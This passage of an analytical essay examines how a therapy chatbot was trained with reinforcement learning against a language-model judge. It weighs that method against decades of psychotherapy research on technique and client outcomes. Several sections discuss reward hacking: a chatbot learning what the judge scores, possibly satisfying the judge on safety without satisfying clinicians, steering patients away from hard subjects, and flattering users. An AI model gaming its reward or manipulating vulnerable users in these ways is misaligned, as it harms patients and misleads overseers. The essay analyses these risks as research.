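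Nearly all of this is conduct, although a cooperative client can raise the score, as with the MITI.

Two CBT practitioners, both members of the team, rated 116 simulated conversations, 23 of them independently. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older study of human therapists had found a reliability of 0.59, so 0.52 is normal for the CTRS. The practitioners agreed most on pacing (0.72) and least on guided discovery (0.23) and the application of CBT techniques (0.35). The team left those last two skills out of the reward, which makes the score more reliable but removes two of the skills most distinctive of CBT.

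The judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the rubric and example utterances. Its rankings of the conversations had an average correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' rankings, close to the 0.58 between the two clinicians. For setting an agenda, the correlation was only 0.30.

The team also tested the judge on 133 transcripts of human counsellors from AnnoMI, a public collection whose creators had labelled each session high or low in quality. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 of the maximum score and the low-quality ones 0.13. The judge can evidently tell good counselling from bad when the difference is large. Training requires it to rank several attempts by the same chatbot, which is harder.

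### How the training worked

A small language model, Gemma3-4B, played the patient. Each patient had a profile listing core beliefs, recurring thoughts, ways of coping and a current situation. One patient believed he was unlovable and worthless, and was stuck on a website he was building. The team started with 106 profiles and used a language model to expand them to 13,093. They instructed the simulated patients to be hesitant and reveal their deeper worries gradually.

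The chatbot was Qwen3-4B. It wrote five replies in each conversation, and then the judge read the whole conversation, scored the skills and checked for four safety violations:

- giving advice about medication;
- failing to address a crisis or imminent risk;
- failing to address abuse;
- failing to address functional impairment, meaning that the patient can no longer cope with ordinary life.

The published reward is

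R = sum over nine skills of (CTRS score / 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety violations)

At each update, the chatbot held four conversations with each of 16 patients. GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group, then made the replies in the better-scored conversations more likely. The judge scored 17,920 conversations over 280 updates. The team estimates the cost at about $700, including $576 for the judge.

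### What the chatbot learned

The two practitioners rated 20 conversations from the original model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The table shows skill scores as a fraction of the maximum and violations as the share of conversations that contained them.

| | Clinicians: before | Clinicians: after | Judge: before | Judge: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
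| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Focusing on key thoughts | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| **Average skill** | **0.15** | **0.57** | **0.16** | **0.59** |
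| Medication advice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Abuse not addressed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Impairment not addressed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Crisis not addressed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Average violations** | **0.38** | **0.20** | **0.38** | **0.13** |

On the original scale, where 3 means satisfactory, the clinicians' average rating rose from about 0.9 to 3.4. A clinician from outside the project rated ten conversations from each model and found a similar gain, from 0.19 to 0.69. The gains in safety are less certain because the samples are small. For example, the fall in unaddressed crises from 0.5 to 0.2 is a difference of about six conversations.

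Training also changed the chatbot's manner. Before, it mostly reassured people. When a patient said they felt like a burden, it told them that they weren't and that it was there with them. After training, when another patient said a project had collapsed, it asked them to describe one moment when they had thought the work had to be perfect and what happened next. Reassurance scores low under this reward because it mainly helps with understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, two of the nine skills. A chatbot with full marks on those two and zero on the rest would average 2/9, or 0.22.

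In a more troubling published transcript, a patient describes anxiety about becoming intimate again with someone, and says that letting their guard down feels like risking everything. The trained chatbot tells them they are catastrophizing, "assuming the worst without evidence". The team labels this as identifying an automatic thought, a CBT skill. But the chatbot hasn't asked whether the other person has done anything to justify the fear.

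Much of the improvement may have come from the chatbot learning what the scale rewards. Its original instructions were to act as a professional CBT therapist and be colloquial and concise. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues left the model unchanged and had an algorithm rewrite those instructions using the judge's feedback. The average score on the nine skills rose from 0.23 to 0.49, nearly three quarters of the way to the 0.59 that reinforcement learning achieved.

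Training the model to imitate transcripts of human CBT therapists lowered its score to 0.15. Copying therapists one line at a time may teach a model little about running a session, or the judge may undervalue how therapists talk. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Tests for jargon, length and new patients

A chatbot might raise its score by using CBT vocabulary. To test this, the team inserted CBT terms into two or three of the therapist's turns in each of 320 conversations, without trying to improve the therapy. The average number of CBT terms rose from 1.87 to 6.38, but the score fell from 0.232 to 0.228. When the team lengthened the same turns without adding CBT terms, the score was 0.227.

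This rules out two crude ways of fooling the judge. It is weaker evidence that the judge would catch behaviour that only imitates the skill, such as announcing an agenda and then ignoring it, or assigning homework that doesn't suit the patient. The researchers chose which tricks to test, and they acknowledge that training can produce tricks nobody thought of.

Two other judges, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored the trained chatbot higher, with averages rising from 0.44 to 0.76 and from 0.31 to 0.79. The gains carried over to two patient simulators that the team hadn't used in training. With 20 conversations per model on each simulator, the average over all 11 skills rose from 0.19 to 0.59 on one and from 0.16 to 0.62 on the other. The improvement was therefore not limited to Gemma's patients, though every patient was still a language model.

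The two skills left out of the reward improved too. With the new simulators, guided discovery rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7, and the application of CBT techniques rose from below 0.1 to around 0.6. The skills overlap, since a chatbot that focuses on a patient's key thought will usually ask questions about it. But the judge also scores all the skills in one reading, so strong performance on some may raise its scores for others. This effect is hard to check because the practitioners disagreed most about these two skills.

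### The price of a missed crisis

According to the published formula, one extra CTRS point on one skill adds 1/6 (about 0.17) to the reward, while missing a crisis subtracts 0.1. A chatbot that overlooked a patient's hint about suicide but gained a point for pacing would therefore increase its reward by about 0.07.

Huang and colleagues say they tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The two largest often made the total reward negative early in training, which they say destabilized the updates and kept the chatbot from exploring enough.

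That explanation doesn't fit the formula well. Before training, the chatbot averaged 0.16 on nine skills, for a total of 1.44, and committed about 1.5 violations per conversation. A penalty of 0.2 per violation would lower the total only to about 1.14. The explanation would fit much better if the software averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, and the caption of the paper's training graph calls the reward a weighted average. The two versions differ greatly in how heavily a missed crisis counts relative to the skill scores.

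| | Skills added | Skills averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one extra CTRS point | 0.167 | 0.019 |
| Cost of a missed crisis | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CTRS points needed to make up for it | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Typical reward before training, with a penalty of 0.2 | 1.14 | −0.14 |

If the skills were averaged, the chatbot would have needed to improve by nearly six points on some skill to offset the penalty for missing a crisis.

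Only differences within a group count in GRPO, so a negative reward shouldn't matter in itself, but a larger penalty can change which conversations in a group rank highest. The judge is unreliable at spotting failures to address a crisis. In the benchmark it flagged 52 conversations for this, but clinicians agreed about only 21, and it missed 5 of the 26 that the clinicians had flagged. With a heavy penalty, such false alarms would often have decided which conversations training reinforced. This seems a better reason for a modest penalty than the one the team gives.

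Violations could still fall under the published formula. When two conversations with the same patient show equal skill, the penalty gives the safer one a higher reward. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so a gap of 0.1 can have a large effect when the four conversations otherwise have similar rewards. The chatbot also seldom has to choose between safety and skill. Asking a patient whether they are thinking of suicide takes one turn and may itself show understanding.

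The team also trained a version with no penalty. The results below are the judge's.

| | Average skill | Crisis not addressed | Impairment not addressed | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.43 |

Learning CBT skills seems to have left safety roughly unchanged. The violation rate was 0.38 for the untrained model and 0.43 for the unpenalized chatbot. Huang and colleagues offer a more complicated explanation, that the unpenalized chatbot may have gamed the skill scores in ways that made it less safe, but the rise is too small to support much. Guided discovery improved without being rewarded, but crisis handling did not. The CTRS has no item for noticing that a patient is in danger, and a chatbot can conduct an orderly session about a patient's perfectionism while ignoring a hint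 about suicide.

Heavier penalties can work. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that trained a chatbot to conduct first psychiatric interviews. The chatbot could earn up to 3 points for clinical quality. It lost 2 points for failing to notice a warning sign and 3 for recommending a treatment that was dangerous for the patient, enough to cancel a perfect interview. The developers counted only the worst failure in each of two groups, so that related failures didn't add up. In simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, the share in which the chatbot failed to send a patient in acute danger to urgent care fell from 30.5% to 12.9%. This shows that the method doesn't generally require small penalties for safety failures, though a penalty of 2 might not have worked in Stanford's project,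 which used a different chatbot, task and judge.

### Who still has to be steered

TherapyGym rewards conduct, but it does not meet the alignment argument's two other requirements, foresight and a short credit horizon. The judge reads the whole conversation, including everything the patient said, and GRPO applies its single score to all five replies.

The chatbot therefore still has an incentive to influence the patient's answers, as MONA's theorem would predict. It isn't directly rewarded for making the patient happier, but a patient who stays calm and agreeable makes its next replies easier to write well, and the judge also scores those replies.

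Suppose Dana mentions that she drinks to sleep. The chatbot can ask about the drinking or stay on the safer subject of her sister. A judge scores the chatbot's conduct in this reply and the next from 0 to 1. Asking is the better move now, but it upsets Dana, and the chatbot then handles the awkward exchange poorly. If it avoids asking about the drinking, the next exchange is warm and well organized.

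| | This reply | Next reply | Credit from the whole session | Credit for this reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the drinking | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Avoid the subject | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

When a reply gets credit for the whole session, training favours avoidance over asking by 1.4 to 1.2. Asking would only tie even if the question earned a perfect score of 1.0. When a reply gets credit only for itself, training favours asking by 0.8 to 0.5. Neither method uses Dana's mood as a reward, but under whole-session credit her mood still affects what the chatbot learns, because it affects how well the rest of the session can go.

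Reply-by-reply credit helps only if the judge recognizes the value of the question. If the judge found it intrusive and gave it 0.4, the chatbot would learn to avoid the subject under either method.

Influencing a patient's later answers is sometimes the purpose of a conversation. The DeepMind project's simulated patients hid important facts until the chatbot had earned their trust. Schmidgall and colleagues illustrate their training with two conversations. In one, the chatbot asks about sensitive subjects too early, the patient denies any problem, and the chatbot misses a crisis. In the other, it builds rapport first, the patient reveals the danger, and the chatbot refers them to emergency care. Rewarding the chatbot for the whole conversation can teach it this patience. But it would also reinforce feigned friendship if that got patients to talk, and the team warns that training could produce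 "manipulative conversational shortcuts".

None of the published TherapyGym tests checked for steering. Researchers could do so by training two chatbots on the same judge, one with credit assigned to whole sessions and the other with credit assigned to each reply, and counting how often each raises subjects that patients would prefer to avoid.

The obstacles to crediting each reply separately seem manageable. Zhang and colleagues argue in *MICA* that comparing replies turn by turn is impractical, because conversations diverge after each reply and a fair comparison at every turn would require exponentially many conversations. That is true if developers follow every reply to the end of the conversation, but a short-sighted method could avoid the problem. It could sample four replies to the same message from Dana, have the judge score them, continue with one, and repeat.

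For TherapyGym's five-reply conversations, this would require five times as many judgments, though the chatbot would write about the same amount. At the same price per judgment, the cost of judging would rise from $576 to about $2,900, or somewhat less because the early judgments would cover shorter transcripts.

The scale itself may be a bigger difficulty, since the CTRS is designed for whole sessions, and nobody can tell from a single reply whether a therapist followed an agenda. But developers have already built turn-by-turn scoring for human trainees. Riachi, Kamber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars*, describe a system in which trainees talk to a simulated patient while a language model comments on each response, using fidelity criteria for acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT. The team chose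 the model by comparing several models' ratings of 49 transcripts with those of human supervisors. *EIBench* also computes a reward for every turn, but bases it on the user's state rather than the supporter's conduct.

### From pleasing the user to pleasing the judge

A shorter credit horizon does nothing about flattery that works in a single reply, as in the therapy-talk experiments. Having a judge other than the user score the replies can help. Telling Dana that her sister is a monster may please Dana, but it earns the chatbot little reward from a judge that scores it on an agenda, a key thought and a plan. Using a separate judge is probably the most useful feature of TherapyGym's reward, and it works even with whole-session credit.

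The chatbot is then rewarded for whatever the judge scores highly. A developer can test the judge in advance, but the same judge scores every conversation, so a trick that works on it will work every time, whereas users differ in what they like. TherapyGym's chatbot had 17,920 conversations in which it could have found such a trick.

TherapyGym's results contain a faint sign of this. Before training, the average violation rate was 0.38 according to both the judge and the clinicians. After training, it was 0.13 according to the judge and 0.20 according to the clinicians. This gap is a little surprising, because the judge had flagged far too many conversations in the benchmark. The chatbot may have learned to address danger in ways that satisfied the judge but not a clinician. With 20 conversations, the gap could also be due to chance. The judge's and clinicians' average skill scores rose by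 almost the same amount, which is good evidence against large-scale gaming.

The evidence from the DeepMind project is stronger. In 60 pairs of interviews, 32 psychiatrists played patients, with one interview in each pair using the original model and the other using the trained one. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and preferred the trained model in 46 pairs. The trained model came out ahead in 55 pairs under an automated judge from the same model family as the one that supplied the reward. In simulated interviews, its advantage was 0.270 under that judge but 0.165 under a judge from OpenAI. So the chatbot had improved, but the judge from the reward model's family overstated the improvement.

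The judge and the psychiatrists also disagreed about which interviews were better. They favoured the same model in 68% of pairs, below the 72% expected by chance given that both usually favoured the trained model. A judge can be right about the average improvement and still judge individual conversations poorly. That matters for GRPO, which trains a model by comparing individual conversations, though the pairs here came from two different models, not from several attempts by one.

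Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested more directly whether models can judge single replies in long courses of counselling. They drew 118 six-session CBT cases from textbooks, the American Psychological Association and a synthetic collection. At nearly 14,000 points, a judge received the latest exchanges and a summary of the sessions so far, and had to choose the best next reply. The correct answer was the counsellor's original reply. Language models wrote the wrong answers, each with a subtle flaw based on one of 21 kinds of bad experience that clients had reported in therapy.

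Given one right and one wrong reply, the best model chose correctly 86.5% of the time. Three licensed CBT practitioners scored 86%, 92% and 94% on 200 of these pairs, so the best model roughly matched the lowest-scoring practitioner. With four wrong replies to choose from, the same model picked the right one only 67.0% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take this drop as a sign that pairs overestimate how well judges work. But the drop is smaller than it would be if the four comparisons were independent, since a judge that was right 86.5% of the time would then get all four right only 56% of the time. Averaged over both tests, the 16 models' scores ranged from 52.6% to 76.7%.

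The benchmark revealed consistent mistakes, which can harm training more than random ones because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Six of the better models chose correctly in 85.8% of pairs when the flaw was overt misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging or belittling the client, compared with 79.4% when it was a harmful effect of treatment, such as worsening problems or loss of hope. Training a chatbot on such models' judgements would do less to discourage these slower harms, which a distressed user is also least likely to notice.

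Improving a judge isn't straightforward. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its score on the five-way choice from 62.7% to 57.8%, while giving it relevant CBT material raised the score to 65.8%. A judge used in training probably faces a harder task than the benchmark, because it has to choose between replies that haven't been deliberately made worse.

Model judges can also score replies so highly that the scores barely distinguish between them. *StoryMI* (2026) generated counselling conversations in the style of motivational interviewing. Model judges gave these uniformly high marks for adherence to technique, including 4.59 out of 5 for conversations written by a GPT model, while human experts' marks varied more. When all the attempts in a group score close to the maximum, GRPO magnifies the small remaining differences, which may have little to do with technique.

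Of the mistakes a judge could make, favouring replies that avoid difficult subjects would hurt Dana most. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 19 counselling models on simulated clients who resist, for example by arguing or changing the subject. A model judge gave four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, some of the highest marks, and on a CTRS-based measure all four did better with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. These models had mostly responded to resistance by explaining psychology and gathering information rather than addressing the resistance. Qin and colleagues conclude that the judge rewards avoidance. They say that human experts contradicted its rankings, but the experts rated only six specialized models and none of the general-purpose ones. Backing off from a resistant client can also be good counselling. But if the judge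 does reward avoidance, scoring Dana's chatbot one reply at a time would still train it to avoid the subject of the drinking.

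## Whether good technique predicts good results in human therapy

A better judge might detect when a chatbot avoids the subject of Dana's drinking. But even a judge that applied a fidelity code perfectly would help her only if clients improve more when their therapists score higher on the code. Psychotherapy researchers have tested this for decades, mostly by having raters score recorded sessions and correlating the scores with how much each client improved.

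Psychotherapy researchers usually distinguish adherence from competence. *Adherence* is how closely a therapist follows the treatment's prescribed methods, and *competence* is how skilfully the therapist uses them. A therapist who assigns homework every week is adhering to CBT, but it takes competence to choose homework that the client will manage to do.

### Adherence, competence and improvement

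*Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of 36 studies. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Webb and colleagues wrote that one explanation is that adherence and competence do little to change symptoms, but they warned that results varied a lot from study to study.

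The largest later analysis gives more support to competence as a predictor of outcomes. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) covered 62 studies of adults. It also examined *integrity*, which combines adherence and competence with keeping out methods from other therapies.

The last column of the table converts each correlation into the probability that, of two clients picked at random, the one whose therapist scored higher also improved more. This comparison is closer to training, which works by ranking conversations. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the probability for a correlation r is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

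| Analysis | Score | Correlation with outcome | Higher score goes with better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Adherence | 0.02 | 51% |
| | Competence | 0.07 | 52% |
| Power and colleagues, most studies | Adherence | 0.06 | 52% |
| | Competence | 0.17 | 55% |
| | Integrity | 0.15 | 55% |
| Power and colleagues, studies that allow for differences between therapists | Adherence | 0.04 | 51% |
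| | Competence | 0.03 | 51% |
| | Integrity | 0.23 | 57% |

Some therapists get better results than others with nearly all their clients, perhaps because they are warmer, and a rater may give them higher marks for the same reason. The studies in the last three rows use statistical models that separate this effect from the effect of technique. With the two separated, competence barely predicts outcome, but that estimate comes from only seven samples with 517 patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true figure could be zero or still 0.17. The integrity results are significant, but they rest on three or four samples each, and the studies define integrity differently.

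When a study had ratings for several sessions, Power and colleagues used the ones closest to the end of therapy. This may make competence look more useful than it is, because some clients have already improved by then, and a client who is feeling better is probably easier to treat competently.

Competence correlated most strongly with outcome in treatment for anxiety, at 0.34. An earlier analysis of seven CBT studies, which Power and colleagues summarize, found correlations of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In treatment for addiction, the correlation was negative. These comparisons are rough because the team ran many of them, but they suggest that rewarding CBT technique is better supported for anxious or depressed clients than for someone who drinks to sleep.

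Research on children has found similar results. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, found a correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcomes, and no significant correlation for competence. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* points out that a correlation that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes.

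A Swedish study comes closer to the way developers test chatbots. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* describes 29 therapists in Stockholm who treated 85 patients for depression or anxiety. The researchers scored each therapist's competence in role-plays with a standardized patient, much as TherapyGym scores a chatbot on simulated patients. The real patients improved a great deal, by 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations, but neither the role-play scores nor adherence predicted which of them improved most. However, the study was so small that, even counting every patient as independent, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17.

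### From a counsellor's skill to a client's drinking

In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose (2009) proposed that motivational interviewing works through a technical and a relational part. In the technical part, skilled counselling leads clients to voice more change talk (arguments for changing) and less sustain talk (arguments for carrying on as they are), which in turn leads them to change. In the relational part, the counsellor's empathy and collaborative attitude help clients change.

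Magill and her colleagues have tested the chain twice. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 studies with 1,004 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants, and nearly all the original researchers supplied their raw correlations directly. In the table, "skills" are techniques that motivational interviewing recommends, such as reflections and open questions, and "lapses" are techniques it discourages, such as warnings and confrontation. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

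| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More skills → more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| More skills → more sustain talk | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.40 |
| More lapses → more change talk | −0.17 | n.s. |
| More lapses → more sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Higher share of skills → higher share of change talk | not tested | 0.11 |
| More change talk → better outcome | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| More sustain talk → better outcome | −0.24 | −0.19 |
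| Balance of talk favours change → better outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy → better outcome | not tested | n.s. |

Therapists' skills are linked to more change talk (0.55), but also to more sustain talk, contrary to the theory. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. Using shares instead of counts removes this effect, and the link between skills and change talk drops to 0.11. That link probably isn't just an artifact of counting, because studies that follow sessions utterance by utterance find that change talk is more likely than sustain talk right after a recommended technique.

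Two of the MITI's summary formulas are weaker predictors. The share of complex reflections had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of change talk, and the ratio of reflections to questions had no significant correlation with it. Among human counsellors, a high score on either measure is almost no help in predicting what the client will say next, let alone whether the client will drink less. The language models that Jha and colleagues tested far outscored an experienced psychiatrist on both measures.

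The evidence linking what clients say to what they do is clearer for sustain talk, in which clients argue for carrying on as they are, than for change talk. Clients who use more sustain talk do worse afterwards, while the amount of change talk alone does not predict how they do. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports the same pattern among harmful drinkers in Goa, India. However, *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2016), which reviewed 37 studies without pooling their numbers, finds that change talk is associated with good outcomes.

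Suppose the chain works exactly as the theory says, in straight lines and with no other influences. The correlation between the counsellor's share of recommended techniques and the client's outcome is then the product of the two links:

0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

So both links can be real even when the association across the whole chain is almost too weak to detect. A reward for the first link would improve outcomes very little unless it pushed technique well beyond the range found among counsellors.

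Rewarding the middle of the chain, what the client says, would be riskier. Someone who argues for drinking may already have decided to go on drinking, in which case the sustain talk reflects that decision and doesn't cause the bad outcome. A chatbot could reduce Dana's sustain talk just by changing the subject whenever she defended her nightly drink.

### Therapists who differ too little and ratings that vary too much

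These findings don't show that technique is useless, because a correlation can only reflect differences between the therapists in a study, and these therapists have usually had the same training and supervision. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist scored above the minimum for adequate adherence and competence. A narrow range of scores may also explain the result for empathy in motivational interviewing, since the counsellors averaged 4.3 out of 5. Magill and colleagues recommend studying empathy in ordinary clinics, where counsellors probably vary more.

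If the correlation between skill and outcome is 0.30 among all the people who might try to counsel someone, it falls to about 0.16 in a group whose skill varies half as much. Unreliable ratings then lower it further. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

The clinicians in TherapyGym agreed at a level of 0.52. If we assume the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.8, the formula reduces 0.16 to 0.10, which lies between Webb's and Power's results for competence. Researchers in Power's analysis had also rated only about a third of the sessions on average, so a client's outcome could depend on a session nobody scored. A fairly strong effect could therefore produce the published numbers, but these calculations can't establish that one exists.

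Differences may be easier to see at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence had no consistent relation to outcome, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst.

This matters for chatbots because training can start from a very low level. Clinicians' ratings of TherapyGym's chatbot rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6. The Stockholm therapists averaged about 3.4 per item on a revised version of the same scale. We can therefore learn most from the human studies about differences among therapists who are already as good as the trained chatbot, and very little about the improvement from 0.9. Learning to ask about a problem instead of reassuring everyone could help clients a lot, even if going from 3.4 to 5 doesn't help them.

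### The responsiveness problem

Therapists also adapt to their clients, which can remove the correlation altogether. Stiles and Shapiro (1994), in *Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor*, criticized researchers for assuming that a technique works like the active ingredient of a drug, so that clients who get more of it should improve more. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, explained that clients need different amounts of a technique. If a good therapist gives each client about the right amount, no client suffers from having too little, and the amount no longer predicts who does well.

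In a hypothetical example, four clients drink too much. Two of them need two questions about their drinking per session. The other two, Dana and Omar, avoid the subject and need six. Each question a client needs raises their score by 2 points, and each extra question irritates them and lowers it by 1. Clients who need more questions would score lower if they were asked none. Other events in the clients' lives raise or lower their scores by 4 points. The therapist correctly judges how many questions each client needs.

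| Client | Questions needed and asked | Improvement with no questions | Improvement with the questions | Gain from the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Dana | 6 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Omar | 6 | −4 | 8 | 12 |

The technique helps every client, and it helps Dana and Omar a lot. But clients who got two questions and clients who got six both improved by 12 points on average, so the correlation between the number of questions and improvement is zero.

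The correlation can even be negative. If each question were worth only 1 point, the four clients would improve by 14, 6, 10 and 2. The questions would still help all four, but the correlation would be −0.45, because the clients with the most stubborn problems got the most questions and still improved less on average.

If the questions are again worth 2 points, but a poor therapist ignores what clients need and tosses a coin to decide whether to ask two or six, average improvement falls from 12 to 9 while the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.19. The evidence for the technique looks better even though the therapy is worse. Stiles and colleagues point out that, in general, a positive correlation reflects how many clients are getting too little of something, not how important it is.

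If a developer saw the 0.19 correlation and rewarded a chatbot for each question, the chatbot would learn to ask everyone too many. Average improvement is 10 when each person is asked six questions, which is less than the attentive therapist achieved, and falls to 6 when each is asked ten. Training depends on which of two replies is better for the same person at the same moment, and a correlation across different clients doesn't show that.

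The argument's obvious weakness is that researchers can use it to excuse any disappointing result. Stiles and colleagues list researchers who turned to it only after failing to find the correlation they expected. One team found no link between therapists' smiles and nods and clients' progress, and suggested that the timing of smiles might matter more than their number.

Experiments can help, because randomly assigning how much of a technique therapists use breaks the link between the technique and how much clients need it. But therapists may compensate in other ways. In a pair of studies from 1981, interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred for help. All four styles drew out similar amounts of information and feeling, because the interviewers and mothers adjusted to each other.

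### Rigid adherence

If therapists do best by adapting, following a manual too closely should do harm. Power and colleagues cite a study of drug counselling for cocaine users in which clients did better with counsellors who adhered moderately to the manual than with those who adhered very little or very much. A straight-line correlation can miss this pattern. In another study of treatment for cocaine dependence, adherence seemed to matter more when client and therapist had a weak relationship.

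Stiles and colleagues warn that therapists who are still learning are especially likely to blurt out a phrase from the manual without noticing the client's state. The manuals usually instruct therapists to judge when to use each technique, so the problem comes from applying them mechanically. Stiles and colleagues also retell the case of a therapist who sharply told a teenager to get his dirty shoes off the couch. The remark would have scored poorly on most rubrics for warmth, but it became the turning point of the treatment, supposedly because the boy's father had never set him any limits.

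Therapies that use different techniques also tend to produce similar results, with some exceptions, such as exposure to the feared situation for phobias. A therapist from another tradition could therefore help clients about as much as a CBT therapist and still score badly on the CTRS.

### The alliance

The *therapeutic alliance* is the working relationship between client and therapist, including their bond and their agreement on what they are trying to do. It predicts results better than most measures of technique. According to figures that Power and colleagues collect, the alliance accounts for 7.7% of the variation in outcomes (a correlation of 0.28), and the therapist's empathy accounts for 7.8%. Webb's team found that competence was less closely related to outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance.

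Stiles and colleagues argue that a good alliance is a sign that the therapist has used techniques in a way that suits the client, rather than a technique itself. People who rate the alliance have to judge whether the therapist did the right thing in context, and people who rate competence make a similar judgment. That may be why competence correlates somewhat more strongly with outcome than adherence does.

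This gives developers a reason to prefer scores that judge how well a reply suits the person over scores that count reflections or questions. But such judgments are harder to make reliably, as TherapyGym's clinicians found with guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques.

The alliance would be a dangerous reward if users rated it. Clients often rate it in therapy research, and their answers reflect how much they like and trust the therapist. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. A chatbot could therefore use flattery to raise its alliance ratings, even though the alliance is one of the best predictors of good results in human therapy. A supervisor could rate the alliance instead, but Dana's delighted answers may impress the supervisor too.

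### What the correlations justify

The evidence gives developers some reason to reward competence, especially in CBT for anxiety and depression, but little reason to reward adherence for its own sake or to target the MITI's ratios. However, all of this evidence comes from people who were not maximizing their scores. Some trainees must reach a set score to qualify, which gives them a reason to please the rater, but few get the thousands of scored attempts that a chatbot gets in training.

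Suppose conscientious therapists both set a clear agenda and remember what frightened a client last week, but only remembering helps the client. Agenda setting will then predict good results among therapists. A chatbot rewarded for setting an agenda will learn to set one, but the reward won't train it to remember clients' fears, so its clients will be no better off. This could happen even if agenda setting and outcomes had a correlation of 0.5.

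A low correlation is also a poor guide to what training would do. In the example of the four drinkers, the number of questions didn't predict results, yet a chatbot that never asked questions would improve a lot by learning to ask them. A reward could teach it to ask the right number if the judge could tell when Dana had been asked enough.

To find out, researchers would have to change the score and measure how people's outcomes change. They could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot trained on a fidelity code or to the same chatbot without that training, then have assessors who don't know which version each person used evaluate them some weeks later. If the training improved outcomes by 0.17 standard deviations, a trial with about 540 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing the effect of a single reply would take far more people. Repeating the trial with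 versions saved early and late in training would also show whether users' outcomes keep improving as the score rises.

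## What training does to an incomplete list of criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI have already run part of that experiment outside counselling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions and checked at intervals whether its answers improved along with its score. They measured two failures separately: judges crediting criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and rubrics omitting something that matters.

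The reply that promises Dana it will always be there gets full marks because her rubric has no criterion about promises, so the fault is in the rubric. The judge would be at fault if the rubric required the reply to ask about her drinking and the judge gave credit for a remark that alcohol disturbs sleep.

### Credit for things the answer didn't do

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the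 panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members rejected / weight of all new credits

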